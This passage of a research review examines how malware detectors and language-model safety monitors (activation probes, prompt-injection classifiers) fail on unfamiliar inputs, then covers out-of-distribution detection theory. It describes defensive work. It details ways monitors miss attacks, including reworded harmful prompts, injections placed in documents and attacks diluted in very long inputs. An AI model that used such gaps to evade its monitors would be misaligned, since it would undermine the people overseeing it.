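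Detectors can also use the absence of an action as a shortcut. Some malware stops early when it detects a sandbox, so very short sandbox traces are likely to be malicious. The detectors learned to give short traces high scores, although on endpoints short traces are no more likely than others to be malicious. This inflated the sandbox results. Families that probably evade the sandbox were easier to detect there than other families (90 against 83 percent) but harder to detect on endpoints (20 against 23 percent).

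Kaya and colleagues also tried rejecting unfamiliar traces using ReAct, a method that scores how unusual an input is from the activity inside the network. With the cut-off set to reject 10 percent of ordinary sandbox traces, it rejected 53 percent of the malicious endpoint traces and 39 percent of the benign ones. With a stricter cut-off, it rejected 68 and 46 percent, and the detector caught 26 percent of the malware among the remaining traces, or about 8 percent of all the endpoint malware. Earlier work on malware that changes over time had found much higher rejection rates for malicious than for benign programs, but here both classes differed from the training data.

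Using training data closer to the endpoint mix and training the detector to treat traces of the same program from different environments alike together raised detection from 17 to 22 percent. Training on endpoint traces helped more, but detection reached only 49 percent, still far below the sandbox result. More endpoint data might help further, since the training set contained only about 500 malicious programs and doubling the training data had added about 5 percentage points.

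The endpoint traces are eight years old and come from one company's customers, so the exact rates may not apply to current products. However, *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) finds that the traces AI software leaves on a computer can still distinguish sandboxes from real machines, although it does not measure how this difference affects learned detectors.

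### False alarms or missed malware?

Researchers who study drift often expect unfamiliar software to cause more missed malware than false alarms. *ADAPT* (2025) assumes that malware changes more than benign software and uses this to derive a higher error bound for malware. The assumption fits periods when criminals release new malware families while benign programs stay much the same. In the toolchain experiment, however, only the benign software was unfamiliar, and the errors were false alarms.

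*Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) tests detectors on software that differs from their training data, including packed programs when the detectors were trained on unpacked ones. The results suggest that detectors are more likely to misclassify benign software under such shifts, because honest developers also pack or disguise their code, for example to protect intellectual property.

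*Malformer* (2026) trained several detectors on a large dataset and tested them on a smaller, separate one that contained mostly malware. Several of them tended to label files benign. MalConv2 was right only 51.6 percent of the time and missed many malicious files, whereas in Canale's experiment it had flagged 31 percent of the unfamiliar benign files. The same kind of network can therefore err in either direction, depending on its training data and on what is unfamiliar about the new files.

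Canale also reports a near blind spot. Linux malware for LoongArch, a Chinese processor design, appeared only in the last four days of the collection, after the training period. Every tree ensemble labelled this malware benign. A MalConv network trained on Linux files scored it 0.85, high enough to flag it at a 1 percent false-positive rate but not at 0.1 percent. But the 69 test files were nearly identical builds of one program, so they amount to a single example.

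## How do detectors of malicious prompts treat unfamiliar text?

Developers screen prompts for several kinds of misuse. A harmful request asks a language model for help with something dangerous. A jailbreak tries to get round the model's safety training. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone has placed in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from what its user wants.

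Two designs of learned detector are common. A text classifier is a separate model that takes the text itself as input, usually a small language model trained further on labelled prompts. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the activations of the language model receiving the prompt. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word). Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a probe that reads one token at one layer has a 4,096-dimensional feature space. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results.

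The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe that reads them adds almost no computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check every prompt. Probes also seemed likely to generalise well, because if a model represents harmfulness internally, a probe that finds that representation should work on any wording.

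### Unseen harmful prompts pass as benign

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how detectors of malicious prompts treat unfamiliar text, using seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained an SVM on the last layer's activations at the last token of each prompt to separate one malicious dataset from one benign dataset. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98 percent for every combination.

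They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The benign training data came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the malicious data from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The test sets were HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests, and Dolly, which contains only benign prompts. The ranges cover the seven models.

| Malicious training set | HarmBench detected | AdvBench detected | Dolly wrongly flagged |
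| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTailsEval | 11–31% | 12–43% | 12–21% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0–8% | 0–15% | 5–11% |

Accuracy was 0 to 43 percent on unseen harmful prompts and 79 to 95 percent on unseen benign ones. Random guessing would have caught half of the harmful prompts. Most errors were harmful prompts labelled benign, and the probes trained with ForbiddenQuestions labelled nearly everything benign.

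An imbalance in the training labels is an unlikely cause of this pattern. If most of the training prompts had been benign, the drift towards a constant answer that Kang and colleagues found could produce it, but Wang and colleagues used at most 500 prompts from each dataset to keep the classes closer to balance. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam, using 1,750 benign emails but only 50 to 150 spam ones, and tested them on text-message spam. Compared with balanced training, the detection rate at a 1 percent false-positive rate fell by about 6 percentage points. This is weak evidence about the direction of errors, though, because fixing the false-positive rate cancels out any general shift of the scores towards "benign".

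A likelier explanation is that the harmful and benign training prompts differed in form. The harmful ones, from BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions, are mostly questions, while the benign ones, from Alpaca, are largely instructions. The unseen harmful sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, are also mostly instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would therefore do very well on the familiar data and then label the unseen sets benign. This is a conjecture, but it fits what Wang and colleagues found when they changed the wording of prompts.

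### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues first compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases. For each word or phrase in a prompt, such a classifier looks up how much more often it occurs in malicious training prompts than in benign ones, then multiplies these ratios. The classifiers' accuracy on familiar data was between 84 and 100 percent, and mostly above 95. Since word counts alone do this well, a probe's success on the same data doesn't show whether it detects harmfulness or relies on particular words, so Wang and colleagues next edited the prompts.

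GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, replaced the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the prompt's grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless versions, compared with at least 98 percent of the originals. After GPT-4o also changed the sentence patterns of the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes flagged 0 to 17 percent of them.

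The high rate for the harmless versions is good evidence that sentence form influenced the probes, even if some of the replacements read oddly because GPT-4o was asked for words that resembled the harmful ones. The low rate after rewording is harder to interpret. The probes could have detected that the prompts were harmless, but the same kind of probe also labelled most unseen harmful prompts benign, so the reworded prompts may just have been unfamiliar.

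Alarming words also caused false alarms. The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless questions in the XSTest dataset, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The probes are thus likely to flag harmless prompts worded like the malicious training data and to miss harmful prompts worded differently.

Using an earlier layer or another type of classifier made little difference. But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100 percent of the time. The models can therefore distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones, which the probes failed to learn to do from their training data.

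Those four datasets are public, so the models' training data may have included them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that the best of ten text classifiers fell from 91.0 percent accuracy on public prompts to 33.8 percent on 145 newly written ones. The new prompts may also have been harder, so earlier exposure may not explain the whole drop.

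### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on far more varied data. Its 18 datasets contain 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. They cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information, along with benign material such as company emails.

Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which holds out each dataset in turn and scores its prompts with a probe trained only on the others.

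| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of malicious-benign pairs that the probe ranks wrongly rises from 4 to 88 in 1,000. These figures are averages, and results vary widely between datasets. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of software tools, the Llama probe detected 99 percent of the injections and the probe for the smaller Qwen model detected none, although both were trained on the same prompts. The label that a probe gives to unfamiliar text can therefore depend on which model supplies the activations.

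Most of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. A linear classifier trained on the activations identified a prompt's dataset 89 percent of the time. Detectors were also less accurate on unfamiliar datasets that contain both labels. On one that was half malicious, accuracy fell from 94.5 percent when only some of its prompts were held out of training to 69.1 percent when all of them were.

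To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Each feature ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. Fomin trained a linear classifier on these features and then measured how much each feature's weight depended on any single dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out, the retention is

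rⱼ = the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i.

Suppose a feature that responds to email headers has a weight of 2.0 after training on datasets A, B and C. Without A the weight is 1.9, without B it is 1.8, and without C it is 0.2. The ratios are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1, so the retention is 0.1. Nearly all of the feature's weight came from dataset C.

Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this measure, 28 percent of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama and 44 percent for Gemma. The share ranges from 14 to 56 percent as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7. Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature has no lasting link to harmfulness. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly identifies that kind will lose its weight when that dataset is left out.

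These features don't explain the fall in AUC either. Removing all 14 of Llama's shortcuts changed the AUC by 0.1 percentage points, because other features replaced them, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets lowered accuracy by 1.75 points on average. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of email injections but fell by 34 on InjecAgent, which suggests that some information that identifies a dataset also helps identify attacks. Rebalancing the classes changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points, which is further evidence that the label mix is not the main problem.

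### Why this drop is milder

An AUC of 0.912 looks much better than detecting 0 to 43 percent of harmful prompts partly because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. If every unseen harmful prompt scored 0.3 and every benign one scored 0.1, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss every harmful prompt.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B are more directly comparable, because both researchers report detection rates at a fixed threshold on the same two datasets.

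| Training data | AdvBench detected | HarmBench detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions (Wang and colleagues) | 15% | 8% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval (Wang and colleagues) | 42% | 29% |
| All other datasets in the collection (Fomin) | 91% | 43% |

More varied training data probably accounts for much of this improvement, although the probes also differed in other ways, such as the token they read. But when Fomin tested on AdvBench, the training data still included HarmBench, and vice versa. Withholding both from training reduced the detection rate across the two from 71 to 45 percent, not far above Wang and colleagues' better result. Much of the advantage therefore came from training on a closely related dataset.

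Fomin's probe also classified most of these harmful requests as benign. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 57 percent of HarmBench and flagged 6.8 percent of all benign prompts.

The benefit of varied training data depends on what the probe has to detect. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on one kind of real conversation and tested them on other kinds. The median AUC was 0.87 for recognising high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and only 0.59 for replies that fail to follow the user's instructions. Training on one kind of conversation was nearly enough to cover the rest for high-stakes situations, but a probe for instruction-following needed examples of each kind.

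### Text classifiers at a fixed threshold

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied three published text classifiers that detect prompt injections: ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas set each classifier's threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary benign prompts, then kept it fixed while changing the kind of text.

| | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
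| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| Jailbreak prompts missed | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Injections in documents missed (two sets) | 65% and 69% | 22% and 69% | 90% and 97% |
| Ordinary documents flagged | 40% | 15% | 3% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words flagged | 46% | 19% | 13% |

These classifiers were built for data that resembles the jailbreak prompts but not the documents. On the documents, ProtectAI v2 missed about two thirds of the attacks and flagged 40 percent of harmless documents. Its AUC was 0.44 on one set of injections and 0.42 on the other, slightly worse than guessing, so no threshold would have made it useful.

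Biswas stresses that the classifiers were confident when they missed an attack, rating missed attacks at least 0.99 likely to be benign on average. This figure is less informative than it seems, because the thresholds for flagging an attack were so low that any missed attack had to have at least a 0.97 probability of being benign.

A better indication is the average score over all attacks, including those the classifier caught. The larger Prompt Guard model caught 78 percent of the attacks in one set of document injections, but its average score for all the attacks in that set was only 0.09. Anyone who read the scores as probabilities would have thought most of these attacks were harmless. Calibration error, a standard measure that compares scores with how often inputs are malicious, was just 0.06 across all 838 documents because only 60 of them contained attacks. For the attacks alone, the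 error was 0.91.

Two text classifiers with the same architecture and purpose can treat much the same unfamiliar text in opposite ways. Fomin also tested ProtectAI v2 and a similar classifier from the company Deepset. ProtectAI's flagged 4 percent of benign prompts and none of the plain harmful requests, while Deepset's flagged 82 percent of the benign prompts and nearly all of the harmful requests. A harmful request need not contain an injection, which partly explains ProtectAI's zero, but Deepset's false alarms are clearly errors.

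### How Gemini's probes handled long inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes without long inputs, then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens and were mostly ordinary program code. The probes score every token, and their designs differ mainly in how they combine the scores.

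| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights (attention) | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Sum of the highest scores from 20 scoring rules | 10% | 0% | 82% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long inputs added to training | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

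The five probes missed similar shares of short attacks. On long inputs, two missed nearly every attack and another flagged most harmless prompts. Arithmetic explains both failures. For example, suppose a probe averages the scores of all tokens and labels an input malicious if the average is positive. If the 50 tokens of a harmful request each score 4 and the 900,000 harmless tokens around them each score −1, the average is −0.9997 and the probe labels the input benign.

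Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but gives longer harmless prompts more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59 percent chance. The form of the model determines the direction of the error, as it did for ReLU and radial-basis networks.

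Averaging over short windows solved most of the problem without long training data. Training on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The choice of architecture helped less with attacks that become apparent only over several messages. The window-based probe missed 26 percent of them, compared with 36 percent for the attention probe and 63 percent for the plain average. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked to judge the conversations, missed 14 percent but wrongly flagged 20 percent of similar harmless conversations, compared with 11 percent for the window-based probe.

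Kramár and colleagues also had the probe pass uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8 percent of prompts gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work.

### Adding matched harmless examples

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found probes that err towards "malicious". Their probes monitor AI agents and should raise an alarm when the emails, files or web pages an agent reads contain an injection. In the usual training data, the benign examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations, so attacks tend to occur at certain points in a conversation and to follow longer texts. A classifier that used only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the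 text, and no information from the model, reached an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98.

For a stricter test, they compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. They also made look-alikes, which have the same formatting as the attack but contain a harmless notice. The standard probes flagged most of the clean twins and most of the look-alikes, probably because the only training examples these inputs resembled were malicious, as with the toolchain that Canale withheld.

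Kale and Vishwanath then expanded the training data with clean twins, look-alikes and attacks without special formatting. They trained on some tasks in four simulated applications and tested on other tasks, then repeated the experiment with two applications withheld entirely. The table gives medians over six open models at a threshold of 0.5.

| Share flagged | Standard probe | With matched examples |
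| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean twins, familiar applications | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alikes, familiar applications | 98% | 11% |
| Unformatted attacks, familiar applications | 98% | 96% |
| Clean twins, new applications | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes, new applications | 94% | 10% |
| Unformatted attacks, new applications | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications, false alarms fell sharply with almost no loss of detection. In new applications, false alarms also fell, but the probe missed many more unformatted attacks because its scores were lower overall. Its ability to rank formatted attacks above their clean counterparts hardly changed there, with the AUC rising from 0.90 to 0.92. When Kale and Vishwanath instead set each threshold to flag 1 percent of the new application's ordinary traffic, the standard probe caught 87 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the probe trained with matched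 examples caught 74 percent. The extra data therefore did not make the probe consistently better at finding attacks in new applications.

The same data also helped a simple text filter based on word counts, reducing the share of look-alikes it flagged in familiar applications from 81 percent to 4 percent. But its threshold worked poorly in new applications, where the filter caught 38 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 87 percent when the threshold was set using the new application's traffic.

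### Asking the model to classify the prompt

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, kept the training prompts the same but changed the model's input. After the user's message, they added a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, and the probe read the activations at the end of that instruction. The system then discarded the instruction so that it did not affect the reply. They used leave-one-dataset-out testing on three models, ranking the harmful prompts from nine datasets against a shared pool of benign ones.

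The average AUC rose by 3.8 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 for Qwen 3.5 9B. An instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", with no mention of harm, raised it about as much. The request to classify seems to make the activations easier to separate, whatever the labels are.

The wording mattered more at a strict threshold. The table shows the average detection rate over the nine datasets at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

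| Model | No added instruction | "Malicious" or "benign" | "A" or "B" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 51% | 23% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 18% | 42% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 30% | 35% | 34% |

Naming the real classes greatly improved the probes for Llama and Gemma, but even the best of these probes missed about half of the malicious prompts from unseen datasets. With Gemma, the detection rate on HarmBench rose from 17 to 62 percent, but with Qwen, the rate on a set of attempts to extract a secret password fell from 15 to 0.5 percent.

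## Can a separate test recognise unfamiliar inputs?

A two-class detector has no output for inputs unlike its training data, so developers sometimes add a second test, called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. It scores how familiar an input looks and compares the score with a threshold. Developers rarely have unfamiliar inputs when they choose the threshold, so they set it using familiar ones, for example so that 95 percent of them pass. The miss rate here is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, and the AUC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input is scored as less familiar than a random familiar one.

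### Three kinds of score

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, measured by the maximum softmax probability. This is the largest of the class probabilities, and a low value suggests that the input is unfamiliar. If the scores for three classes are 4, 1 and 0, exponentiating them gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the largest probability is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. The energy score is the logarithm of that sum, or 4.07. Adding 10 to every class score leaves the probability at 0.94 but raises the energy score to 14.07, so the two tests can disagree about an input.

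Distance scores use the numbers in the classifier's last hidden layer, which are its learned features. Developers compute the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those averages. An input with features h then gets the score

d(h) = the smallest value of √((h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)) over all classes c.

This is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. If the features are uncorrelated, calculating it means dividing each difference by that feature's standard deviation before combining them. If a file differs from the nearest average by 3 in a feature with a standard deviation of 1, and by 8 in one with a standard deviation of 4, its distance is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. Other tests measure the distance to the nearest individual training examples.

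Density scores require a separate generative model, which learns how the inputs are distributed without using their labels. The score for an input x is log p(x), and inputs with low scores count as unfamiliar.

### What a classifier discards

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that confidence and distance scores do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Low confidence means that the classifier does not clearly favour one known class, and a large distance means that the input's features are unusual. A classifier learns whatever separates its known classes, and its training does not require it to keep information that would distinguish those classes from anything else.

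Suppose a detector of malicious documents receives two numbers, the kilobytes of script (x₁) and the kilobytes of embedded data (x₂). Benign documents average 5 kilobytes of script and malicious ones 7, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. Embedded data averages 10 kilobytes with a standard deviation of 3 in both classes, so it does not help to predict the label. The best classifier ignores x₂ and computes the gap between the malicious and benign scores as 2(x₁ − 6). (The numbers are invented.)

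| Document | x₁ | x₂ | Confidence | Distance in the learned feature | Distance in both inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical benign | 5 | 10 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous but familiar | 6 | 10 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Strange | 5 | 310 | 0.88 | 0 | 100 |

The strange document has 100 standard deviations more embedded data than average, but the classifier has discarded the only number that shows this. The document's distance score is therefore zero, the lowest possible, which marks it as completely familiar. The classifier is also less confident about 48 percent of ordinary documents than about this one. A confidence test would flag the ambiguous document before the strange one, even though the ambiguous document is ordinary.

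A real network may not discard x₂ completely. If training left a weight of −0.01 on it, the extra 300 kilobytes would lower the gap from −2 to −5 and raise the confidence in "benign" to 0.993. This is a small example of Hein and colleagues' result that ReLU networks become more confident far from their training data.

### How often the tests fail

Li and colleagues reproduced this failure with photographs. They trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of only 0.537. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks.

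A test can also wrongly flag familiar inputs as unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and classifiers are less confident about them because more than one label is right. These photographs come from the training distribution, but confidence scores separated them from images of unknown classes with an AUC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers on three sets of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to pass 95 percent of familiar images, a test based on the maximum softmax probability missed 66.5 percent of the unfamiliar ones on average. If a test for unfamiliar files had the same error rates, and 1 percent of a million new files were unfamiliar, it would flag 3,350 of the 10,000 unfamiliar files and 49,500 familiar ones. Only about 6 percent of its alarms would be correct.

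For a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, four confidence scores each failed to flag 95 to 96 percent of sentence pairs from a different dataset as unfamiliar. Failing to flag an unfamiliar input does harm only if the model also misclassifies it. The model may have classified many of these pairs correctly, because the dataset has the same three labels as the training data.

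Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the learned features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how much information those features contain. Developers could not do this in practice because they would need the unfamiliar images in advance. Even this classifier made errors on the harder sets. The researchers call these errors irreducible for any test that uses the same features, but that claim is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might do better.

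Much of the remaining error came from features that did not help detect the unfamiliar images being tested. When the researchers used those images to choose how many directions in feature space to keep, the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so developers cannot know which directions to keep unless they know what will be unfamiliar.

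Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap across 19 settings with documents, text and photographs. A classifier that had seen the unfamiliar class separated it with an AUC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no test trained only on familiar data did as well. The gap was small for one class of document, at 0.985 against 0.937, but much larger for one topic of online discussion, where the classifier scored 0.88 and the best of the other tests scored 0.60.

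Balachandran's study also shows that a bad result can come from a faulty experiment. One test had an AUC of 0.326 on office memos, much worse than guessing. The memos were meant to be unfamiliar, but the model had trained on that class, so the test correctly rated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the AUC rose to 0.911.

### Larger models and training on outliers

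A larger model trained on more varied data may keep more of the information that a small one discards. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested, trained on images from across the internet, missed 45 to 56 percent of the hardest unfamiliar images, depending on the confidence score, while a much smaller standard network missed 77 to 82 percent. Even with the larger model's features, the linear classifier that had seen the unfamiliar images had an error (one minus its AUC) of over 5 percent.

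Across 54 models, more accurate classifiers generally had better confidence scores. But some of the best results are misleading, because the "unfamiliar" test images came from a larger collection that those models had trained on.

Developers can also train the classifier on examples of strange inputs, a method called outlier exposure. The training loss becomes

average loss on familiar examples + α × average loss on outliers,

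where the loss on an outlier is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, and α sets how much the outliers count. Li and colleagues applied this to a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with other photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most of the unfamiliar datasets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. The network also became more than 10 percent less accurate on altered or newly collected pictures of the classes it knew. A malware detector trained in this way might similarly become less reliable on new versions of familiar programs.

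Adding a class for "anything else" has a related weakness. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then put bottles and cans in that class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like the classes it knew.

Another proposal is to measure uncertainty about the model's weights, for example by training several networks and checking whether their predictions differ. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty vanishes as familiar data accumulates, although unfamiliar inputs still exist. But it vanishes only if the data eventually determines all the weights, and the data never determines the weight on a feature that does not vary in training, such as a new Android permission. Networks with different random starting weights could therefore still make different predictions about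 an app that requests that permission.

### Why density is no simple cure

A density score does not depend on what information a classifier keeps, and an accurate density model would give the 310 kilobytes of embedded data in the documents example an extremely low probability. However, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in the training set, and concluded that likelihoods alone cannot identify the training set or inputs like it.

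A test that treats high-density inputs as familiar can miss unfamiliar ones. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the point with the highest density can be unlike any typical example. Suppose an input has 10,000 independent features, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared features add up to about 10,000, so nearly every input is about 100 from the origin. An input with every feature exactly zero is therefore very unusual, but its density is about e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times that of a typical input, so the test would rate it the most familiar input possible.

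Developers can test whether an input is typical by checking whether some summary of it has an ordinary value. The result depends on which summary they choose. Li and colleagues point out that the all-zero input is highly atypical when judged by its distance from the origin but perfectly typical when judged by the average of its features.

Density also depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. Suppose half of all programs are spread evenly between 0.01 and 1 megabyte and the other half between 10 and 20 megabytes. The density per megabyte is about 0.51 for the small programs and 0.05 for the large ones, so the large ones look more unusual. If developers instead record the base-10 logarithm of the size, the same small programs spread over 2 units and the same large ones over 0.3. The average densities are then 0.25 and 1.66, so the small programs look more unusual.

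*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that these problems remain even when the model gives the true density everywhere, and even with few features, so better generative models alone cannot solve them.

A ratio of two densities avoids the dependence on coordinates. By Bayes' rule, how likely an input is to be unfamiliar depends on p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar), and a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. But familiar data provides only the denominator, and a more accurate model of the denominator can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data rates −2 and 2 as equally strange and has an AUC of 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the familiar data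 far to the left rates larger values as stranger, which happens to be correct here, and has an AUC of 0.92.

The same conflict between fitting familiar data and detecting unfamiliar images appears in real features. A density model of ImageNet features got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images as its fit to the familiar data was made worse. A modern diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, detected photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on photographs of textures.

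Researchers have tried many repairs, including likelihood ratios, typicality tests and corrections for image complexity (*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026). *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes generative models as worse at this task than discriminative models. Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites a work whose title describes the effect as rare in tabular data, the form that most malware features take. The dependence on coordinates also applies to tabular data.

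### When can familiar data be enough?

Learning theorists ask whether any method could learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. They call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection learnable for a set of possible situations if a single algorithm, given a large enough sample, can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error in all of them.

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs is impossible without restrictions on the distributions involved. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar distribution. Mimicry creates this kind of overlap on purpose. Suppose an input has a probability of 0.2 among familiar inputs and 0.3 among unfamiliar ones. If 10 percent of all inputs are unfamiliar, it is probably familiar (0.18 against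 0.03). If 90 percent are, it is probably unfamiliar (0.02 against 0.27). The training data contains no information about that percentage.

Detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended the impossibility result to algorithms that may decide, after seeing some data, how many more examples they need. Any finite sample leaves gaps where the unfamiliar inputs could lie. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). For α = 0.1 this bound is 9 percent, while accepting every input as familiar gives an error of 10 percent.

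Further assumptions can make the problem solvable.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable if the algorithm chooses its sample size? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | No |
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| The density of either group is smooth, to a known degree | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
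| The familiar region is convex | Not with two or more features | Not with two or more features |
| The familiar region is convex and its distribution has a density | Yes | Not with two or more features |

If the algorithm knows the gap τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, it can accept every input within τ of a training example. No unfamiliar input can be that close, and with enough examples the accepted regions cover nearly all familiar inputs. If the familiar region is convex, the algorithm can instead accept everything between the training examples. This second method fails if most familiar inputs lie on the edge of a circle, because a polygon drawn through sampled points touches the circle only at its corners. Requiring the distribution of familiar inputs to have a density rules this case out.

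Fang and colleagues add that when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap, ordinary neural networks can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs without further assumptions only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

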